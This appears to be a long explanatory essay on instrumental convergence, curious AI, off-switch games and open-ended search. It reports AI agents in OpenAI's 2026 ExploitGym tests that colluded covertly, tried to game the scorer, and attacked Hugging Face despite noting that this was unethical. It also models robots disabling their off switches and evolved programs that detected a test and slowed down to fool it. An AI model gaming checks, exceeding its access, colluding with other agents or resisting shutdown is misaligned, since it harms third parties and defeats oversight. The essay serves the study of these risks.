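People sometimes overstate what Turner and colleagues proved. Their results cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They acknowledge that real tasks are rarely like that and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but did not prove, that powerful agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

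The theorems also don't cover knowledge-seeking. By the reasoning about options A and B, information has no value to an agent that already has the best policy for a world it can see completely. The case for instrumental curiosity has to rest on the value of information, which depends much more on the particular task.

### Does useful mean likely?

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help most agents, many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both object to that inference. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he would rather have the time. Thorstad would find the money useful too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

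One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is assuming something about its desires. This answer seems only partly right. An agent's moral objection to robbing banks doesn't weaken because robbery gets easier, but time and the risk of failure are drawbacks for almost any goal, and both should fall as ability rises.

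Gallow then accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat a superintelligence's desires as random. He assigns a random value to every complete way the world could go, and asks whether the agent is more likely to make some choices than others. In a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to choose either, whatever they are. Biases appear only when there are more options or a series of choices. The agent then leans towards options that leave less to chance, because an option with many possible outcomes averages the good ones with the bad ones and so is less often the best available. It also leans towards keeping its current desires, which bears on whether a machine's goals would survive its own rewriting. Finally, it leans towards choices that leave it more options later. For example, if it sees a new prize each day for ten days and can take only one, the first prize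 has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will wait nine times out of ten.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. There may even be a bias against self-improvement, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter, and that leaves more to chance. Keeping options open can also mean risking death. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because more choices may follow from it.

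Gallow and Turner agree about options but disagree about what an agent might care about. Gallow's agent can care about what it does along the way as well as where it ends up. For example, a machine that wants to spend its time calculating π may not want to stop to conquer the world.

Thorstad tests the theorems by replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in, so we could make the agent safe by telling it that the network exists. If this seems absurd because any intelligent agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. A defender could reply that only differences the agent cares about should count, and that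 the outside world has far more of those. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the agent's values, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need no such assumption.

His other main objection is that trained systems are not random draws from all possible goals. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but nobody would conclude that he had nearly become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways of rearranging the numbers that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. A developer trains a system towards particular behaviour, so the likelihood that training produces a bad goal matters much more than the number of bad goals that exist.

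Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. In an online discussion, Elstner concedes that the theorems describe what happens when one picks from a collection of agents, but points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards individual trained agents.

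Training does sometimes produce the wrong goal. Thorstad himself mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then ignored the chests and collected keys when keys were plentiful. He thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that can give the right answer may not act on it.

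### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, but the people who built the benchmark didn't know that.

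*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. The three investigated on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on their message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

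OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI was slow to realise that its agents were responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk the company gave.

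Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets to steal answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They looked to other agents' runs, stored at Hugging Face, to learn how the scorer worked.

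The agents were wrong about the scorer. They had attacked another company to learn about a check that OpenAI had never set up, and the flags they already had would have passed.

So they wanted particular facts because those facts would change what they did next. If someone had told them the truth about the scorer, they would have lost their main reason for the attack. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply once the intrusion had turned up nothing useful about scoring, which also roughly fits instrumental curiosity. But many runs ended at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to loss of interest.

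Some of the agents' behaviour fits Bostrom's list poorly. Agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the others, and "recruiters" sought volunteers among agents with little budget left. An agent concerned mainly with its own survival or success would not do this. The investigators found that agents joined in partly because they thought the research would be widely useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

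Training could explain most of this behaviour more simply than a law about all possible goals. Developers train models to complete tasks and pass tests, and OpenAI describes the main model involved as highly persistent. Faced with an impossible test, a system trained this way might well keep trying things until one worked. This is an inference, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The behaviour still supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which an ordinary assigned goal led agents to seek information and access that nobody had asked them to seek, but it gives no sign that they wanted lasting power over anyone.

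The incident also bears on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of them joined anyway. One refused and called the activity malicious, which a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong noted with approval. But Thorstad's main argument is that to justify fears of catastrophe, one must show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and cheating on a test is very far from that.

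The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is unusually good evidence about motives. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the material. OpenAI could redact what they published, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour.

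Poor containment explains why the agents got so far. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the same behaviour in a product might have ended early, which is mildly reassuring about the fourth claim but less so about the second and third. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Stronger containment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they had been working together to cheat the scorer for more than a day before they turned to it.

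## Would a machine that values knowledge protect people?

Containment can fail, as it did at OpenAI, so it matters how a capable machine would treat people if nobody could stop it. Some writers expect that valuing knowledge would make it safer. The entrepreneur Elon Musk thinks a curious machine would want to keep people around because they are interesting. Schmidhuber, who developed the theory of compression progress, expects such machines to lose interest in us and leave for space. The physicist David Deutsch argues that anything able to create new explanations can also correct its own moral mistakes. If any of them is right, that weakens the third claim, that the search for knowledge will conflict with what people want.

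### Too interesting to lose

Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023. That July, he said he wanted to build a good artificial general intelligence (AGI) "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk meant this as a safety plan. In remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He proposed instead to make AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that teaching an AI to play the hero teaches it to play the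 villain (the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil double in Nintendo's games). He admitted that curiosity was just the best idea he had.

Building an AI to value knowledge is attractive because nobody has to write down the whole of human ethics, and the AI doesn't permanently preserve the opinions of one company in one decade. Curiosity also gives a machine a reason to prefer a living thing to its raw materials. A rainforest contains far more information than the same weight of ash, and burning it destroys most of that information. A machine that expected to keep learning would hesitate to destroy anything it couldn't recreate.

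By February 2026 Musk was relying on the idea more heavily, because he had given up on control. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying that it would be foolish to expect people to stay in charge of machines whose total intelligence was a million times greater. He thought people could still give the machines good values. He said xAI's mission was to understand the universe, and he tried to derive everything else from that. Understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI with this goal would spread both. It would also want to know where humanity was heading, so it would let humanity continue to expand.

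Truth matters in this plan because an AI with delusions can't discover new physics. In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Musk's stronger claim that strict adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI.

### What scientists do to interesting things

Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. Someone can be interested in something and study it without wanting it to flourish. A curious AI might find suffering more informative than happiness, or it might make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group.

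The theory of information gain supports him. Someone who cared only about finding out what makes people happy would learn faster by controlling their lives, because when people live as they please, too many things change at once for a good experiment.

Musk's comparison also leaves out most of the alternatives. Suppose an AI learns 1 unit of knowledge from a year of watching a bare planet, 100 from a year of watching human society, and 10,000 from a year of purpose-built experiments using the same matter and energy. Musk is then right that people are much more interesting than rocks, but the AI still replaces them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It. They call an AI that valued truth above everything "lethal", because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. Musk told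 Patel that robots would be less interesting than people because they would all be alike. Zvi answers that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different.

Even a machine that found people the most interesting thing in the universe might soon lose interest in them. Alexander gives the example of scientists who have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

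Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations that need little computing power until it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He concedes that parts of his essay are overdramatic. The whole prediction also depends on the machine being maximally curious. A machine that was curious and also cared about people would have a reason to accept slower experiments, as human researchers do when they ask for consent. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan.

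His other objection is that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune might really want to be certain about the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. Orseau's information-gain agent would have no reason to do this, since it gets no reward from a world it can already predict. But if developers can see only that an AI keeps investigating things, they could easily confuse the goal "learn as much as possible" with "be as certain as possible".

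xAI's own record shows how far a trained system can drift from a stated aim. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 4, the company's model at the time, had been searching for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions, including questions about Israel and Palestine. A week earlier, a previous version had praised Hitler, and xAI had apologised. Looking up the owner's views is an odd way to seek the truth. The episode tells us little about what a superintelligence would do, but it is good evidence that announcing a goal doesn't install it.

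Alexander doesn't think the fear of inverted morals justifies the plan either. He points out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it stayed anti-Nazi. If such inversions were common, a curious AI's values could be inverted too, and it could end up preferring moon dust to cities.

His most practical point is that curiosity is hard to remove once it is built in. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he built it to be curious from the start, he couldn't stop it that way. In 2026 Musk would presumably answer that orders won't work on a machine so much more intelligent than we are. If so, people get one attempt at choosing its values, which is a reason to want a much better argument for curiosity than the comparison between Earth and Mars.

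### Bored, and gone to space

Schmidhuber accepts that AIs' interest in life will fade, since compression progress stops once they understand a thing. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it. He expects most to prefer space, which is hostile to people but suits robots and has far more resources, since the Earth's biosphere gets less than a billionth of the sun's light. He also predicts that self-replicating robot factories will transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

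In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber predicts that these machines will at first want to understand life, the history of their own origins and the physical laws behind both, and that their best sources of information will then be one another. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he similarly says that superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians. He also says that people are cleverer than ants but haven't set out to kill them all.

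The comparison with ants is not very comforting. Builders often destroy nests without any ill will, because the nests are in the way of a house. Ants survive partly because people have no use for most of the places where they live, but the machines Schmidhuber describes would find a use for the whole solar system.

His figure for sunlight can support either side. If the Earth's light is less than a billionth of the sun's output, a machine that cared about people even slightly could easily spare it, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to. Such a machine would also begin on Earth, before it had any factories in the asteroid belt, when the nearest metal and electricity would be ours. Schmidhuber expects many kinds of AI with partly conflicting goals to compete for survival. Some might protect people, but they would have to survive against others that didn't.

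His hope is for intelligence more than for human beings, and he doesn't promise that people will do well. He writes that humans won't play a significant role in the spread of intelligence, "but that's OK", because civilisation is one step in the universe's progress towards greater complexity. Musk came close to this view in 2026 when he told Patel that the spread of intelligence would be a good thing, though he added that he was very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

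### A machine that can change its mind

Deutsch disputes the assumption that a machine has some fixed drive and everything else follows from it. Musk, Alexander and Schmidhuber largely share that assumption.

In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch argues that only people create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says they do it by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, including whatever the brain does, so some program must be able to create explanations too. Deutsch calls such a program an AGI and thinks it would be a person in the full moral sense. He considers it a kind of racism to deny this because the program runs on silicon.

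A person can question any goal, including his own. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) contrasts an AGI with a chess program. Every advance in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through to play the most interesting move, invent a new game or refuse to play. Its objectives are ideas like any others, which it keeps revising as it thinks. Deutsch goes further in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, saying that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations.

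On this view, a machine that turns the world into paperclips is close to a contradiction. To outwit everyone who tried to stop it, it would have to be able to rethink anything, including its goal of making paperclips. Deutsch claims that forcing a mind into a single obsession makes it worse at overcoming unexpected difficulties.

Deutsch's argument also implies that forced obedience is a mistake. A program that can't think certain thoughts isn't an AGI, because its designers have removed the ability that would have made it one. Controlling a real AGI with rewards and punishments would be brainwashing a person. Some of these people would eventually rebel, as human slaves have, and Deutsch thinks they would be entitled to. He would treat an AGI like a child, by giving it full rights and a place in an open society where people can criticise any idea. He accepts that some AGIs would be criminals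 and "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are", but he doesn't think the danger would be of a new kind.

Deutsch's main evidence comes from prehistory, when people with modern brains spent hundreds of thousands of years inventing almost nothing. He thinks this was because their cultures crushed new ideas in childhood, so people used their creativity to copy their elders exactly. This led to stagnation, not to anything like a paperclip disaster. His guess is ingenious, but we have little direct evidence about how Stone Age parents treated inventive children.

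More recent history suggests that a mind can be open about physics and closed, or indifferent, about morals. Musk himself gave an example when he told Patel that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to be very truth-seeking, or their inventions would not have worked. They were truth-seeking, and their inventions served those governments. Deutsch could answer that open societies win in the end, but that would not protect the people who die before then.

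Criticism also has to start from existing principles. In Alexander's account, the people who rejected slavery already held mostly good principles, such as kindness and freedom, along with the bad one that slavery was acceptable. They noticed the contradiction and dropped the bad principle. A machine that began with no concern for people might have no contradiction to notice. It could criticise its beliefs indefinitely and become better informed and more consistent without becoming kinder.

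Deutsch's confidence that machines would not leave us behind depends on how soon people can be enhanced. He argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology will remove those limits. But it is much easier to run a program on a faster chip than to speed up a brain, so machines could be far ahead for a long time before people caught up.

Deutsch's argument would also not cover the machines that companies are building. Developers train today's models to meet testable objectives, and he says anyone who wants to create an AGI will have to abandon that method. By his standard, those models are not people, however many discoveries they make, and he gives no reason to expect them to correct their own morals.

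### Clever machines and worthless goals

Deutsch's picture conflicts with Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that a machine of any intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that can predict what would happen if it built a factory can use that knowledge to make malaria drugs or paperclips. Improving its predictions makes it better at making either, but doesn't determine which it aims to make.

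The thesis is about what is possible, though people often read more into it. It doesn't imply that a worthless goal is likely, so it is compatible with Thorstad's point that developers train systems towards particular behaviour rather than drawing goals at random.

Some philosophers reject the thesis because they are moral realists, who believe there are moral facts, just as there are facts about prime numbers. They argue that a superintelligence would discover these moral facts because it would be better than we are at discovering facts. They also argue that anyone who truly understands that torture is wrong has some motive not to torture. On this view, a machine that valued knowledge enough would become good by learning what morality requires.

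Each step is open to doubt. Even among realists, many think that a person can know what is right and not care. Bostrom also pointed out that the thesis could survive even if the realists were correct on every point, since a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand a moral truth. Acting on the moral truth might also be bad for us. If the universe ought to contain as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that feels more of it.

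A machine that sincerely looked for moral truth could still be dangerous, whether or not it found it. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (Beren, 2026) proposes a way to keep moral inquiry open without relying entirely on its conclusion. The AI would spread its confidence over many value systems and adjust it as moral evidence came in. It would also work within a kind of constitution that protects a minimum level of welfare, along with the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to continue. Most of the protection would come from the welfare minimum, which designers would still have to define and build in.

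### A machine that wants to know what people want

A more modest plan is to focus the machine's curiosity on what people want. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley have developed this into a formal theory. The machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and has to learn them from what the person does, including reaching for the off switch.

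*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea as a simple game. A robot considering an action can take it immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

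Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +4 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −3. Switching off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If it is bad | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 4 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who is always right | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Waits for a human who errs one time in ten | 3.6 | −0.3 | 2.04 |

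Waiting for an informed human doubles the average payoff, because the human blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the action's value to the human, *π*(*U*) is the chance that the human allows it, and E is again the average. Here Δ = 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure of itself should wait. The reasoning is the same as in the choice between options A and B, where a free forecast could only help. In this game the human's decision is the forecast.

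The robot should wait only if the human's decision carries information. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield only 0.6, and the robot should disable the switch. With the original odds, the robot should wait as long as the human is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

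Sometimes a robot ought to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler shut it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because such a robot would be easy to stop but useless.

In the basic game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is unlikely with a very capable machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of the human's operating system, with equal probability. Only the assistant knows which version the code works on, and only the human knows which version she has. She is equally likely to have either.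 Code that matches her system has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5.

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human is sometimes better off when a helpful machine bypasses her. But she may find it hard to tell this machine from one that bypasses her for its own ends. Giving her more information may not solve the problem, because Garber and colleagues show that it can make the assistant defer less.

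### When the machine stops asking

As the robot learns from people, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. Once it is sure that the action is worth 4, waiting for the human, who errs one time in ten, yields only 3.6 on average, so the robot does better by disabling the switch and acting.

The robot doesn't have to be certain that the action is good to prefer acting without waiting for the human. If *p* is its confidence that the action is good, acting at once yields 7*p* − 3 on average and waiting yields 3.9*p* − 0.3, so acting is better once *p* passes about 87%. A very confident robot is also less likely to be swayed by the human's protests. If a robot that is 60% confident sees her press the switch, its confidence falls to 14%, and it agrees that it should stop. A robot that is 99% confident falls only to 92%, and concludes that she has probably made a mistake.

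Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. They add that a capable machine would not wait until it was sure, because it could disable the switch now, study people until it knew the answer, and then act only if the action was good. If its research is reliable, this plan yields 2.4, compared with 2.04 for leaving the decision to the fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants in their game, and that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn and then decide.

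None of this is harmful if the machine has learned correctly, because then it resists only when the human is about to make a mistake. The danger is a machine that is sure and wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips, and people hope its uncertainty will persuade it to let them switch it off. Instead, it asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

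Russell objected that such a machine is 100% certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. A machine that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no problem with a machine that only wanted to keep watching, if this was guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the machine would have a reason to ask about that too.

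Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any method anyone currently knows how to specify would end up far from what people really value, however much the machine observed. The machine has to infer preferences from behaviour, which is a poor guide to them. For example, Alexander mentions that he wrote and rewrote his article several times while frowning and cursing at the keyboard, and an observer who took this at face value might conclude that he enjoyed it.

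Russell thinks the method need not be perfect. If the machine settled on preferences that were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve by themselves. That seems right if the error is small in the sense he means, but a nearly complete list of human values could lead to a terrible result if it left out freedom. Alexander declined to take a side, and thought the dispute depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

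The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine. According to Alexander, MIRI's position is that developers don't know how to put this kind of uncertainty into a system trained by deep learning, the method behind modern language models. Russell accepted this for deep learning alone, but thought future systems might combine it with parts that people can program directly.

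Uncertainty is still useful despite the objection. A machine that knows much less than people do about what they want has good reason to accept correction. That could remain true for years, giving its designers time to find their mistakes. But the protection lasts only as long as the machine thinks it can learn from people, and it may end sooner as the machine becomes more capable.

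## Can people predict or steer a system built to invent?

Unlike a machine that tries to learn what people want, some of the most inventive programs have no target. They produce something, keep it if it differs from what came before, and build on it. Computer scientists call this *open-ended search*. It bears on the third and fourth claims because it is hard to say whether people will want something nobody has thought of yet, or whether they could stop it.

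### Searching without a target

Most programs that search for a solution have a target. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, generates a population of candidates, scores each one by how close it comes to the target, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. This works until the score rewards steps in the wrong direction. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this deception and illustrate it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

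Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal. It scores a candidate by its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*)

Here *x* is what the candidate did, *μᵢ* is its *i*th nearest neighbour, and *k* is the number of neighbours counted. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The program copies the highest-scoring candidates and adds any that score above a threshold to the archive.

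Suppose robots can stop anywhere along a corridor, and earlier ones stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres. With *k* = 3, a new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores their average, 0.83. A robot that stops at 20 metres scores 15. The program copies the second robot, even if the exit is at 2.6 metres. Once a few more robots have stopped near 20 metres, new robots that stop there score low, and the search moves to other places.

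Lehman and Stanley found that searching for new behavior can work much better than searching for a goal. They evolved small neural networks to drive simulated robots through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Selecting the robots that finished nearest the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, selecting at random solved it in 4, and novelty search, which selected robots for finishing in new places, solved it in 39. The program checked whether each robot had reached the exit only to know when to stop.

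The way through the maze first leads away from the exit, so a goal-based search discards a robot that sets off on this route. Novelty search keeps it because it has reached somewhere new, and its descendants can continue from there. Something similar happens with two-legged robots learning to walk. Early ones fall over, and novelty search rewards each new way of falling. Once those run out, a robot has to stay up for a while to do anything new. Novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those from a program that rewarded walking.

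*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes from such results that, generally, the more ambitious the goal, the less a score based on it helps guide a program's search. That probably holds for research too, where a useful early result may look nothing like the final discovery.

Designers who give up the goal can still strongly influence novelty search by deciding what is possible and which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the goal-based program. The robots could now wander into empty space, where there was always a new place to stop and little to learn about mazes. When the program described each robot only by its distance from the exit, it treated robots in opposite parts of the maze as identical, and it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

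### When is a search open-ended?

A maze eventually runs out of new places. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what it would take for a system never to run out. They imagine an observer who watches a system's products arrive one at a time and tries to predict the later ones. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products, the system must meet two conditions:

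- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ for which E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A laboratory's papers are novel to a student who stops reading after the tenth if, for every later paper, there is another that would baffle her more. They are learnable if reading more of them helps her predict later ones, so that she can predict the fiftieth better after reading the forty-ninth than she could after the tenth.

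The example of the noisy television shows why the definition has two conditions. Static fails the first because once the observer has learned that the dots are random, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise fails the second, because the observer learns nothing from the old channels about the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a system that designs aircraft. It could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien expert who finds nothing new in them.

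One of their examples of an existing open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the strongest human players at Go. During training, it found strategies that experts thought unlikely, and it kept finding new ones that could beat people who had studied its earlier play. People can't predict AlphaGo's next move, but they can predict that it will probably win and that it will only place stones on a board. People can often accept a system with unpredictable ideas if they can predict what those ideas could affect.

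Hughes and colleagues also claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define superhuman AI as AI that does a wide range of tasks better than any person, and argue that it would have to create new knowledge. It is unlikely to learn to do that from a fixed collection of human data, because people seldom record the whole process of arriving at an idea. It would have to guess, test its guesses and learn from the results, as scientists do.

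This argument gives good reason to think that superhuman AI needs a long period of discovery, but weaker reason to think that the discovery must never end. A machine could surpass every person at every existing task and then stop improving. One of the paper's own examples is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion variations. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Even a limited period of discovery would matter for control, because discovery is hard to predict and developers couldn't get superhuman AI without it.

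### From what designers want to what the system does

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why a system built to invent would be hard to steer. They separate what the designers hope for (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). In an ordinary program, the first two are close because someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so the designer's job is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

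Their main example is biological evolution. "Survive and reproduce" would have been a very strange instruction for creating a kind and intelligent species. Evolution produced people anyway, but they want food and sex rather than as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that this sort of divergence, which writers on AI safety usually treat as a failure, might even be desirable in artificial agents. They point out that a society devoted entirely to reproduction would sacrifice love, justice and creativity as inefficient, so nearly everything of moral worth exists because people came to pursue more than evolution selected them for. But people are pleased with that outcome because they are the ones who diverged. A designer who wanted to stay in charge of an AI would be in evolution's position, with a creation that no longer followed the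 incentives that shaped it.

Much simpler programs have also behaved in ways their designers did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of researchers' stories by Lehman, Clune and many others, describes how Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly over the ground. Some evolved tall bodies and fell over, which is a fast way to cover a short distance. In another story, Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutation that made a population of self-copying programs copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway. The programs had evolved to respond to the test's inputs by not copying themselves, so the test measured them as slow.

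Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, started with a single hand-written program that copied itself. Parasites evolved from that program, followed by programs that were immune to them, though nobody had designed either. These programs had no information about a designer, and they got round the rules because the search kept whatever the rules allowed. Lehman and Stanley add that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggled to produce anything new, which is evidence against expecting endless invention from simple ingredients.

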